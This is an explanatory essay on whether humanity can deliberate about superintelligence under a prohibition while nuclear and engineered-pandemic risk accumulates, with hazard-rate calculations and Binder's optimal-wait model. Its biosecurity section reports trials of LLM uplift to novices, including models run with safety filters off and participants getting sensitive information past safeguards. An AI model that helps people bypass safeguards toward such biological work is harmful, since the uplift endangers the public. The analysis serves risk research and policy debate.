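# Deliberating about superintelligence without first achieving existential security

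## The long reflection, existential security and a tool-only period

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what future it wants before it takes irreversible steps, such as settling other stars. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out the best-known version of the idea in *The precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk, the risk of an existential catastrophe. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen through human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia.

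In Ord's plan, the long reflection begins only after humanity has made itself safe. A proposal that gathered wide support in 2025 would have people deliberate before reaching that safety. Governments would bar the building of superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, while people decide whether they want it. In the meantime, people would have tool AI, meaning systems they direct to bounded tasks, without broad autonomy or general superhuman ability. This tool-only period resembles the long reflection because people deliberate before taking an irreversible step, but they would still face threats from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and existing AI during it.

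### Ord's three phases

In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains the order of his phases by imagining humanity as a single well-coordinated agent. This agent would first put out the fires in its house and fit alarms and sprinklers against the next one, a phase Ord calls existential security. It would then work out how to use its resources well, which he calls the long reflection. It would use them only after that, in the phase he calls achieving our potential.

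Existential security is a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. To reach it, humanity has to avoid failing in the next few decades, by working directly on the worst present dangers, and also make failure very unlikely for the rest of its future. Ord looks to lasting changes in norms and institutions for the second task, so that people notice new risks at their onset and either manage or avoid them. He does not ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible, or expect anyone to foresee every future danger now.

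One of his reasons for putting security first is that the other work can wait. Later generations can settle what an ideal world would look like, but only present generations can get humanity through the current existential risk, which he put at one in six for this century. He doesn't object to starting the other work early, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that moral philosophers and other writers have already begun the conversation.

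### How risk adds up

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a whole period gives a number, H. If the rate is constant, H is simply the rate multiplied by the length of the period. The cumulative risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at some point in the period, is then

P = 1 − e^(−H)

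The formula is exponential because a catastrophe can happen only if the world is still intact. In each short interval, the probability of having survived so far falls by a fraction equal to the hazard in that interval, so by the end of the period it is e^(−H). At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 50 years, H is 0.05 and the probability of catastrophe, P, is 4.9%, slightly below the 5% that adding the yearly rates would give. Over 1,000 years at the same rate, H is 1 and P is 63%.

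If the hazard rate stays constant, H grows without limit and the chance of survival goes to zero, however small the rate is. Ord's example is a risk of 1% per century, which he would count as an excellent start. At that rate, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, a twentieth of the time it has already existed. If instead each century's risk were a tenth lower than the last (1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on), the risks would never add up to more than 10%, so H would stay at about 0.1 and the chance of surviving indefinitely would be better than 90%. For risk to "stay low" in the sense Ord needs, then, the hazard rate must keep falling or be so small that it adds up to little before the last stars burn out.

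### How long the reflection might last

Ord said the reflection could take as long as it needs to, and in the book he wrote of centuries or more. The EA Forum's *Long reflection*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists longer estimates. The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years, and the writer Wei Dai thousands or millions. MichaelA (2020), in *Quotes about the long reflection*, reproduces an interview in which the philosopher William MacAskill pictured ten billion people debating for 10,000 years what is of value. Later, in the Future of Life Institute's 2018 podcast *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he raised the figure to perhaps a million years. Both times he set the condition that people would first have cut extinction risk to basically zero.

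MacAskill argues that if humanity may be around for billions of years, spending 10,000 years on reflection is like the few minutes a person might spend thinking before choosing a career. Delay itself also loses little. Some galaxies recede beyond reach every year, but Ord puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year, so a million years of thinking would forfeit roughly 0.02% of what humanity could otherwise reach. Risk during the wait is a far greater loss. The table applies the formula to several lengths of wait.

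| Constant hazard rate | 20 years | 300 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 per year | 2% | 26% | over 99.9% | near certain |
| 1 in 10,000 per year (about 1% per century) | 0.2% | 3% | 63% | near certain |
| 1 in 1 million per year | 0.002% | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |

The bottom row is close to Ord's upper bound on total natural risk, about one in 10,000 per century, which he infers from the 2,000 or so centuries humanity has survived. If natural risk were that high, a million-year reflection would more likely than not end in catastrophe, even in a world without weapons, unless people also found protection against asteroids and supervolcanoes. To keep cumulative risk to 1% over a million years, they would need an average hazard rate of about one in 100 million a year, which is almost literally "basically zero".

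MacAskill thought it very unlikely that events would follow his plan, because multiple nations and billions of people rarely coordinate so carefully. Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson have a more basic objection, which the EA Forum entry summarises. They argue that removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement, global governance and cognitive enhancement, the same decisions that Ord and MacAskill want to leave for the reflection. If Stocker and Hanson are right, some of the deliberating has to happen before humanity is safe.

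A recent essay, *For A Deep Reflection*, argues that once AI can automate cognitive labour, a few years of AI-assisted thinking might achieve more than humans could in 1,000 years. A reflection that short would greatly reduce the exposure to existential risk. But the essay relies on superintelligence to do much of the thinking, and nobody would have built superintelligence in a tool-only period. People would have help from tool AI, but they would still have to argue, vote and negotiate at human speed.

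### What a tool-only period would permit and bar

Ord did not have such a period in mind. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), another podcast interview, he advised against trying to slow technology down, because if one country held off, others could go ahead and create a similar amount of risk. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme technological risks, believes this problem can be avoided in the case of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he points out that the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips. One firm makes the machines that etch those chips, and another manufactures the vast majority of them. Governments could therefore verify a limit on computation with the cooperation of a handful of companies, once the United States and China had each decided against superintelligence.

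Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He calls a system that has all three at or above the level of top human experts full artificial general intelligence (AGI), and superintelligence lies beyond that. He would allow many systems short of full AGI, such as an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and the Go program AlphaGo, which is extremely capable but narrow. Systems that combine two of the properties, such as a broad and knowledgeable "oracle" that answers questions but takes no actions, would also be legal, but developers would have to register them and show that the risk of major harm is bounded. He expects such tools to speed up medicine, science and education, and he wants governments to invest in them for defence.

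The hard prohibition Aguirre proposes would cap the total computation that goes into any AI output, including training, at 10^27 operations, and the speed at which a system runs at 10^20 operations per second. Nobody could exceed either cap until an international agreement raised it. For comparison, he estimates that a model of the GPT-4 generation needs about 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second to handle text as fast as a person does.

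A developer of full AGI below the caps would instead need advance approval of a safety plan, and then a safety case that guarantees bounded risk. Without an approved safety case, the developer would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if no one proves fault, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre hopes that companies would give up on AGI under those terms. His plan therefore bans superintelligence with a measurable limit but restrains AGI mainly through licensing and fear of lawsuits, which looks like a much weaker barrier.

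The limit on computation would also become less effective as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites research in which the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, then within five years a developer could do with 10^25 operations what had taken 10^27. An international agency could keep lowering the cap, but he concedes that enforcement would become harder as hardware got cheaper. Another problem is overhang, in which unused hardware or methods build up during a pause and permit a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

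In October 2025 the campaign for a prohibition gained a much larger public with the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the initial signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the broadcaster Steve Bannon. Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban or moratorium in the usual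 sense. Several signatories supported AI tools in medicine and science.

The Institute released a poll of Americans at the same time, in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. This does not support the conclusion of the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, since a person can want regulation and still want superintelligence soon. The 64% figure is the better guide to public support for the proposal, though it comes from an organisation campaigning for it.

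The signatories set no end date for the prohibition. It could last five years or five hundred, depending on when scientists agree about superintelligence and the public accepts it. Neither condition depends on how dangerous the rest of the world is in the meantime.

### Deliberating before security

State risk comes from remaining in a condition, such as a world of nuclear-armed rivals, and grows with the time spent in it. Transition risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls step risk, comes from making a change, such as creating superintelligence.

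A tool-only period postpones the transition risk and gives researchers time to reduce it. During that period, the background risk, the state risk from everything except the creation of superintelligence, keeps accumulating. How long it is worth waiting depends on how fast the transition risk falls compared with how fast the background risk accumulates.

This matters for Aguirre's main argument for patience, which is that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits of superintelligence if people wait until they can build it safely, whereas they could lose everything if they rush. The argument is strong when background risk is small compared with the transition risk that waiting removes, but when background risk is large, people can also lose everything by waiting. Aguirre acknowledges that the tools themselves add to the danger. His answer to whether society can manage them is "a clear...maybe",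 and he warns that powerful models, if companies release them for anyone to modify, could help a malicious person as much as a hired team of weapons chemists would today.

There is also no worked-out route from a halt on superintelligence to existential security. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the question of how the world could reach a state with no significant year-on-year risk of human extinction. It lists the long reflection as a separate item.

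Ord wrote that existential security would give humanity "room to breathe", which the long reflection depends on. Once the hazard rate is tiny and falling, another century of argument adds almost nothing to cumulative risk, so people can continue until they reach conclusions they expect to last. People in a tool-only period would be making an equally irreversible decision without that protection. At a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 a year, each further decade of debate would carry about a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe.

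## Nuclear and biological risk during the wait

Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens probably make up most of the background risk in a tool-only period, apart from the danger that existing AI spreads or that someone breaks the ban. Recent forecasts of both risks are mostly well under 1% a year, but they are hard to compare because some cover epidemics that kill 100,000 people, others wars that kill ten million, and others human extinction. Which size of disaster matters depends on whether the aim is to keep humanity alive or to keep the deliberation going.

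### Ending humanity and ending the deliberation

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could cause human extinction. It could also cause a collapse in which the survivors lose most of their industry and government, which would be an existential catastrophe only if they never recovered. A far less severe disruption, which most people would survive, could still end the deliberation about superintelligence.

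Economists tend to care about whether people can recover from a catastrophe. The Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) multiplies welfare at each moment by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 after extinction. A war that killed fifty million people would leave that term at 1, and the survivors would rebuild. But they would not necessarily resume deliberating about superintelligence. A prohibition on superintelligence would be an agreement between governments, above all those of the United States and China, and if the war broke that agreement, economic recovery would not restore it.

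A war between those two countries would probably end the agreement at once. A war elsewhere or a severe pandemic might also end it, if frightened governments shut out inspectors, suspended elections or decided they needed the most powerful AI they could build. On the other hand, a war that destroyed the main chip factories would hold AI back for years. Some disasters would only cause a delay. Covid-19 killed millions of people and delayed the UN climate summit by a year, but governments kept negotiating.

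Disruption is much more likely than extinction or collapse because a few governments could end a deliberation just by ceasing to cooperate. A pathogen or the famine after a nuclear war would have to reach every remote island to kill everyone. Disruption also matters most for a tool-only period, because it could bring back the danger that people were waiting to reduce. Someone might then build superintelligence with whatever safety methods existed at the time, and humanity would face the transition risk after years of exposure to background risk.

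Distance from the fighting would give limited protection. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) compares two sets of climate simulations of a war between India and Pakistan that puts about five million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. In both sets, harmful ultraviolet radiation rises in the northern and southern hemispheres, with the largest relative increases at high latitudes, far from the war.

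### Nuclear war

One of the most careful recent estimates comes from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. It used interviews and surveys to collect forecasts, and the reasoning behind them, from 110 experts and 41 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045 at 5%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the press release, PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. Over roughly 20 years, these estimates imply annual risks of about 0.25% and 0.05%.

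Ten million deaths would be about one person in 800, far from extinction. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over a century, or 0.001% a year. If estimates from different people can be compared at all, a war that kills ten million is 50 to 250 times as likely as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

The experts and superforecasters answered before New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. The week it expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Under the deal, both sides would do nothing drastic for six months while they talked about a successor. Lewis and Stein saw little agreement on what a successor would contain.

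No treaty has replaced New START. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that President Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep respecting the treaty's central limits. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a new era of arms control that would include China. As of December 2026, the United States was not negotiating arms control with Russia or China.

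Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November for 80 minutes, with nuclear weapons on the agenda. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks. Putin himself said the declaration set no ambitious goals. Kimball considers it weaker than a 2022 statement in which the three countries, along with Britain and France, also named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. The five have held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

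It is hard to say how much this adds to the hazard rate. Without limits, the two largest arsenals can grow, which would make a war deadlier but not necessarily more likely. An arms race would also deepen mistrust between the governments that would have to jointly enforce a ban on superintelligence. If the figures of 5% and 1% were right in 2024, they are probably a little low now.

### Engineered pandemics

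*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the biological risks of large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots. The median expert gave a 0.3% annual chance that people would cause, by attack or accident, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. That estimate rose to 1.5% assuming LLMs acquired certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

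In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a later panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but the answers varied widely. A quarter of the panel answered 0.005% or less, and another quarter answered 1% or more.

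GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals, using historical cases and expert judgement. Its baseline is a 0.15% annual chance that such an attack causes an epidemic. If AI enabled a further 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the chance would rise to 1.0%. In the model, that rise adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Covid-19 killed more people than that, and governments kept working through it.

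In late 2025, crowd forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page gave a higher figure, a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a high-consequence event before 2030, or about 1.7% a year. But the forecast also covered epidemics among animals and crops, most of which would not interrupt a deliberation about AI.

### How much AI helps novices

These estimates depend heavily on whether AI can guide an untrained person through laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices spent eight weeks in a working laboratory with minimal instructions. A randomly chosen half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The tasks modelled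 the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease.

Only 5.2% of the participants with LLMs finished the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Nine people finished in all, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Pooling the results of all the tasks, they estimate that LLMs made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

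LLMs help far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts had also tried. The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

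Earlier trials were smaller or simpler. A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two of them. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, GPT-4 helped 100 experts and students only mildly, if at all. In a later trial, Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.5-fold.

Tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice, is a common explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. If tacit knowledge were the only cause, better models would add little to the danger. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and then join them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the LLM group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested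 that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to bad advice from the LLMs, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, describes evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Neither result shows a novice succeeding in a laboratory with a 2026 model, but together they make the 2025 trial a poor guide to present danger.

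The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues had expected the LLM group to do much better. Their median prediction was that 27% of the group would succeed, and the virologists predicted 40%. After learning the result, the panel lowered its estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Its members had earlier said they would raise the estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found a success rate of 25% with LLMs and 5% without.

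The experts in the 2025 study made the opposite error and underestimated what AI could already do, according to *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's memo on the study. Zhang and colleagues cite a test of virology troubleshooting on which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. That result is close to the condition that led the experts to raise their estimate to 1.5%. Experts therefore seem to have underestimated AI on tests and overestimated it in the laboratory. An annual rate of 0.2% to 0.7% is a reasonable working range for late 2026, though planners should not dismiss the possibility of 1.5%.

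### Larger catastrophes

Forecasts of much deadlier events usually cover all causes together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI advances rapidly, the median AI expert expects a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 10% chance of one from AI. That leaves about 5 percentage points for other causes, or 0.07% a year, though subtracting one median from another gives only a rough estimate. The survey's slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, is closer to a tool-only period. In that scenario, the experts put the risk from AI at 2% and its share of the total risk at about 30%, which also leaves roughly 5 points for other causes.

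*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a forecast of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The mean forecast in March 2026 was 5%, with about 3 percentage points from AI. The remaining 2 points, from other causes, amount to 0.027% a year.

Ord's 2020 estimates are close to that. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and one in 1,000 from nuclear war, which together make about 0.035% a year. Almost all of that comes from pandemics, but other forecasters disagree that pandemics are the larger risk. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, in a 2022 tournament on existential risk with 169 superforecasters and experts, both groups thought biological risks were less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

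### How long a deliberation the estimates allow

Small differences in the hazard rate become large differences in cumulative risk over time:

| Annual hazard rate | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% | over 99.9% |

People planning a deliberation can also start from the total risk they would accept, ε, and ask what annual hazard rate, h, they could tolerate for T years. Setting the cumulative risk, 1 − e^(−hT), equal to ε and solving for h gives

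h = −ln(1 − ε)/T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 10% limit, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, so the tolerable rate is 0.105 divided by the number of years.

| Length of deliberation | Highest annual rate for a total risk of 10% | Highest annual rate for a total risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.05% | 0.10% |
| 50 years | 0.21% | 0.020% |
| 100 years | 0.105% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 years | 0.0105% | 0.0010% |

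Dividing 0.105 by a forecast hazard rate gives the longest deliberation that would stay within the 10% limit, if the rate never changed.

| Event and forecasters | Annual rate | Longest deliberation at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war killing ten million (experts) | 0.25% | 42 years |
| Nuclear war killing ten million (superforecasters) | 0.05% | 210 years |
| Human-caused outbreak in 2028 (panel, after the trial) | 0.2% | 53 years |
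| Human-caused epidemic killing 100,000, with strong AI help (experts) | 1.5% | 7 years |
| Death of a tenth of humanity, causes other than AI (experts) | 0.07% | 150 years |
| Extinction or near-extinction, causes other than AI (Metaculus) | 0.027% | 390 years |
| Existential catastrophe from nuclear war or engineered pandemics (Ord, 2020) | 0.035% | 300 years |

The hazards from war and disease add up, so the time limit for both together is shorter than for either alone. The experts' nuclear figure and the panel's 0.2% for outbreaks total 0.45% a year, which gives a limit of 23 years. Using the superforecasters' nuclear figure instead gives 42 years. So if any disaster of this size would end the deliberation, people have two to four decades, and considerably less if AI greatly helps attackers.

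That is probably too strict for epidemics, since an outbreak that kills 100,000 people need not stop anyone from deliberating. But a conventional war between the United States and China could end the agreement without killing ten million people, and none of the rates in the table includes it. If nothing short of the death of a tenth of humanity would end the deliberation, it could last about 150 years. None of the combined estimates allows a millennium, even if only extinction would end the deliberation. Better defences against pathogens would allow more time under every estimate that includes disease.

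Disruption is less bad than extinction, since humanity might still survive what followed, but it is frequent enough to matter. If, for illustration, disruptions had a 0.3% chance of occurring each year, and each had a 20% chance of leading to an existential catastrophe from a hurried superintelligence, they would add 0.06% a year to existential risk. That is nearly twice Ord's figure for the direct existential risk from nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

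All these limits rest on weak evidence. The world has gone about 80 years without a nuclear war that killed ten million people, but that would be unsurprising at any of the rates under discussion. The chance of 80 such years is 96% at a hazard rate of 0.05% a year, 82% at 0.25% and still 45% at 1%. According to an article on the nuclear survey from the Belfer Center at Harvard, the researchers turned to forecasters' judgement because formal models, wargames and other established methods all have limitations too. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study from the Carnegie Endowment, treats disagreement between forecasters and experts as a measure of uncertainty. By that measure the uncertainty is large, with a fivefold gap between the two groups on nuclear war. For outbreaks, the middle half of the answers that Parry and colleagues first collected would allow a wait of anywhere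 from 10 to 2,000 years. The outbreak forecasts cover one year and the nuclear forecasts about 20, so applying them to centuries is extrapolation.

This uncertainty matters less for short deliberations than for long ones. Suppose the true hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.05% or 1% a year. The risk of catastrophe would reach the 10% limit after 21 years, close to the 20 years implied by the average rate. Over 1,000 years, however, the average rate implies a 99.5% chance of catastrophe, whereas the true chance is about 70%, because the world would probably survive at the lower rate. A rough average is therefore good enough for planning a 20-year deliberation, but the prospects of a 1,000-year one depend almost entirely on how likely it is that the hazard rate is very low.

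## When waiting lowers total risk

Each year of deliberation adds background risk, but a year of good safety research makes superintelligence less dangerous to build. In 2021 Damon Binder published a short model on the EA Forum that uses these two effects to calculate the best date to create a superintelligence and put it to use. On moderate assumptions the best wait is a few decades, but it falls to zero if safety research is slow and background risk is high.

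### State risk and transition risk

The model rests on a distinction Bostrom drew in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014) between state risks and transition risks, which he calls step risks. In his example of a state risk, a soldier looking over a parapet is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he stays there. Crossing a minefield is a step risk, since running twice as fast does not halve the danger. *State vs. step risk*, another EA Forum reference entry, credits Bostrom with the idea but cites an earlier mention by Nick Beckstead in 2013.

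Bostrom thought that if technology stayed as it was in 2014, an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely. Delaying superintelligence by ten years would therefore add little risk, and the extra preparation could make building it much safer. He acknowledged the argument that sooner is better because a well-made superintelligence would protect humanity from asteroids, wars and dangerous new technologies, but that argument assumes that superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever people build it.

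In *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, Kenzi Amodei questions whether the state risk is low. She points to the Great Filter, a hypothetical obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading through space, which would explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, the state risk could be much higher than it looks. But the obstacle could just as well lie in the past, for example in the origin of life, so this is weak evidence that the risk is high.

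Anders Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, plotted the chance that humanity is still alive against time. A state risk makes the curve slope downwards, and a transition risk makes it drop suddenly. If the drop is the same size whenever the transition happens, and the slope is the same afterwards as before, the timing doesn't affect the chance of surviving into the distant future. Delaying superintelligence might shrink the drop, which is a reason to wait, but superintelligence might also make the later slope flatter, which is a reason to hurry.

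An analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell made an early attempt to compare these effects, using a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The analyst found that faster AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme catastrophes, but that the result depended heavily on numbers that are very hard to estimate. In Binder's model, the most important of these numbers are the background hazard and how quickly a launch becomes safer.

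### Binder's model

Binder assumes that launching a superintelligence has only two possible outcomes. If it does what people intend, it ends every other existential risk and humanity achieves its full potential. If it does not, humanity goes extinct. The aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible, whenever it comes. In a 2026 model, Bostrom instead counts the lives of people alive today, which can favour an earlier launch.

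Let λ be the background hazard, which for now is constant, and let p(t) be the chance that a launch at time t succeeds. For the good outcome, humanity has to survive until t and then launch successfully. The chance of surviving until t is e^(−λt), so the overall chance of success is

W(t) = e^(−λt) · p(t)

Waiting longer makes the first factor smaller and, if research is working, the second one larger. Differentiating with respect to time gives

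W′(t) = e^(−λt) · (p′(t) − λp(t))

where p′ is the speed at which p rises. Since e^(−λt) is always positive, W keeps rising as long as p′ is greater than λp. Dividing both sides by p gives the condition for waiting:

p′/p > λ

Waiting lowers total risk as long as each year's proportional increase in the chance of a successful launch exceeds that year's background hazard. Suppose a launch would succeed with probability 80% today and 81% next year. That is a proportional increase of about 1.2%, so waiting a year lowers total risk if the background hazard for that year is below about 1.2%.

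To find the best date, Binder assumes that launch risk, r = 1 − p, starts at r₀ and falls exponentially at a rate δ:

r(t) = r₀ · e^(−δt)

The chance of success then rises exactly as fast as launch risk falls, so p′ = δr. At the best launch date, the gain from waiting a moment longer equals the cost, which means that δr = λ(1 − r). Solving for r gives the risk that people should accept at launch:

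r* = λ/(λ + δ)

Setting r₀ · e^(−δT) equal to r* and solving for T gives the length of the best wait:

T = (1/δ) · ln(r₀(λ + δ)/λ)

The starting risk, r₀, affects how long people should wait but not the risk they should accept at the end, r*. If r₀ is already below r*, the formula gives a negative waiting time, and launching at once is best.

### How long the best wait is

Suppose a superintelligence launched today would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and research reduces that risk at a rate of 10% a year. If the background hazard is 0.1% a year, people should wait until the launch risk is about 1%, which takes 10 × ln(20.2), or about 30 years. Humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving the wait and a 99% chance of surviving the launch, or 96% overall, compared with 80% for launching at once. If the background hazard is 1% a year, people should launch when the risk falls to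 9%, which takes about 8 years and gives an 84% overall chance of survival.

If research reduces launch risk by only 1% a year and the background hazard is also 1% a year, the acceptable launch risk is 50%. The superintelligence is already safer than that, so it is best to launch at once. Waiting a year would reduce launch risk by 0.2 percentage points, but the background hazard would add about 0.8 points to total risk.

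The table gives the best wait and the overall chance of success for several combinations, all starting from a 20% launch risk. The lowest background hazard, 0.035% a year, is Ord's 2020 estimate for nuclear war and engineered pandemics together.

| Rate at which launch risk falls | Background hazard 0.035% a year | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 40 years (98%) | 30 years (96%) | 8 years (84%) |
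| 5% a year | 67 years (97%) | 46 years (94%) | 4 years (80%) |
| 1% a year | 178 years (91%) | 79 years (84%) | no wait (80%) |

The chance of success depends only on the starting risk and the ratio of λ to δ, so it is 84% in two cases even though one wait is ten times as long as the other. Governments might maintain a prohibition for 8 years but not for 79, so faster research would be valuable even if it did not change the final odds.

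Ord's estimate is probably too low for this purpose because it leaves out disruptions that most people survive but that lead to a hurried launch. Adding the illustrative 0.06% a year for these disruptions brings the total close to 0.1%. This extra risk would shrink as safety research made a hurried launch less dangerous.

David Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, uses the same hazard of 0.1% a year to compare launching now with launching in ten years. Waiting a decade adds about 1% in background risk. He reasons that if the risk from AI is 10% today, the delay makes sense only if it would bring that risk below 9%. The exact break-even point in Binder's model is 9.1%, because a background catastrophe makes no difference in the cases where the launch would have failed anyway.

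Launch risk would have to fall by only just under 1% of its value each year. But the tools may make a larger reduction necessary by raising other risks. In the same discussion, Michael Dickens guessed that tool AI would increase other existential risks, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. Denkenberger agreed that nuclear and pandemic risks would probably rise in the years before superintelligence. If the background hazard were 0.2% a year, a decade's delay would have to bring the risk from AI down to 8.2%.

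*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) includes a model in which the risk from superintelligence falls linearly as safety research progresses. Its author guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower that chance by one percentage point. State risks such as asteroids and nuclear war add 0.003% a year, about 300 times less. The author concludes that if there were no other dangers, people could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating significant risk.

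That conclusion depends on treating engineered pandemics and other future technologies as step risks. The author thinks these risks could justify a faster launch. By Ord's estimates, they add up to about 8% over the century. If they accumulate steadily instead, the background hazard is about 0.09% a year, and the chance of catastrophe over 1,000 years is about 60%. Even at that rate, waiting would be well worth it if each year lowered launch risk by a full percentage point. But researchers are likely to solve the easier problems first, so lowering launch risk from 2% to 1% would probably take longer than lowering it from 50% to 49%. Binder's exponential curve allows for this, which is why it is not worth waiting for the last 1% or so of launch risk to disappear.

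### Governments under threat

Humanity's λ is the chance that everyone dies or that civilisation never recovers. A government may care more about its own survival, and a war could destroy it while most of humanity survived. Its λ is then higher than humanity's. Since the acceptable launch risk is λ/(λ + δ), Binder concludes that the government will rationally accept a higher launch risk than humanity should.

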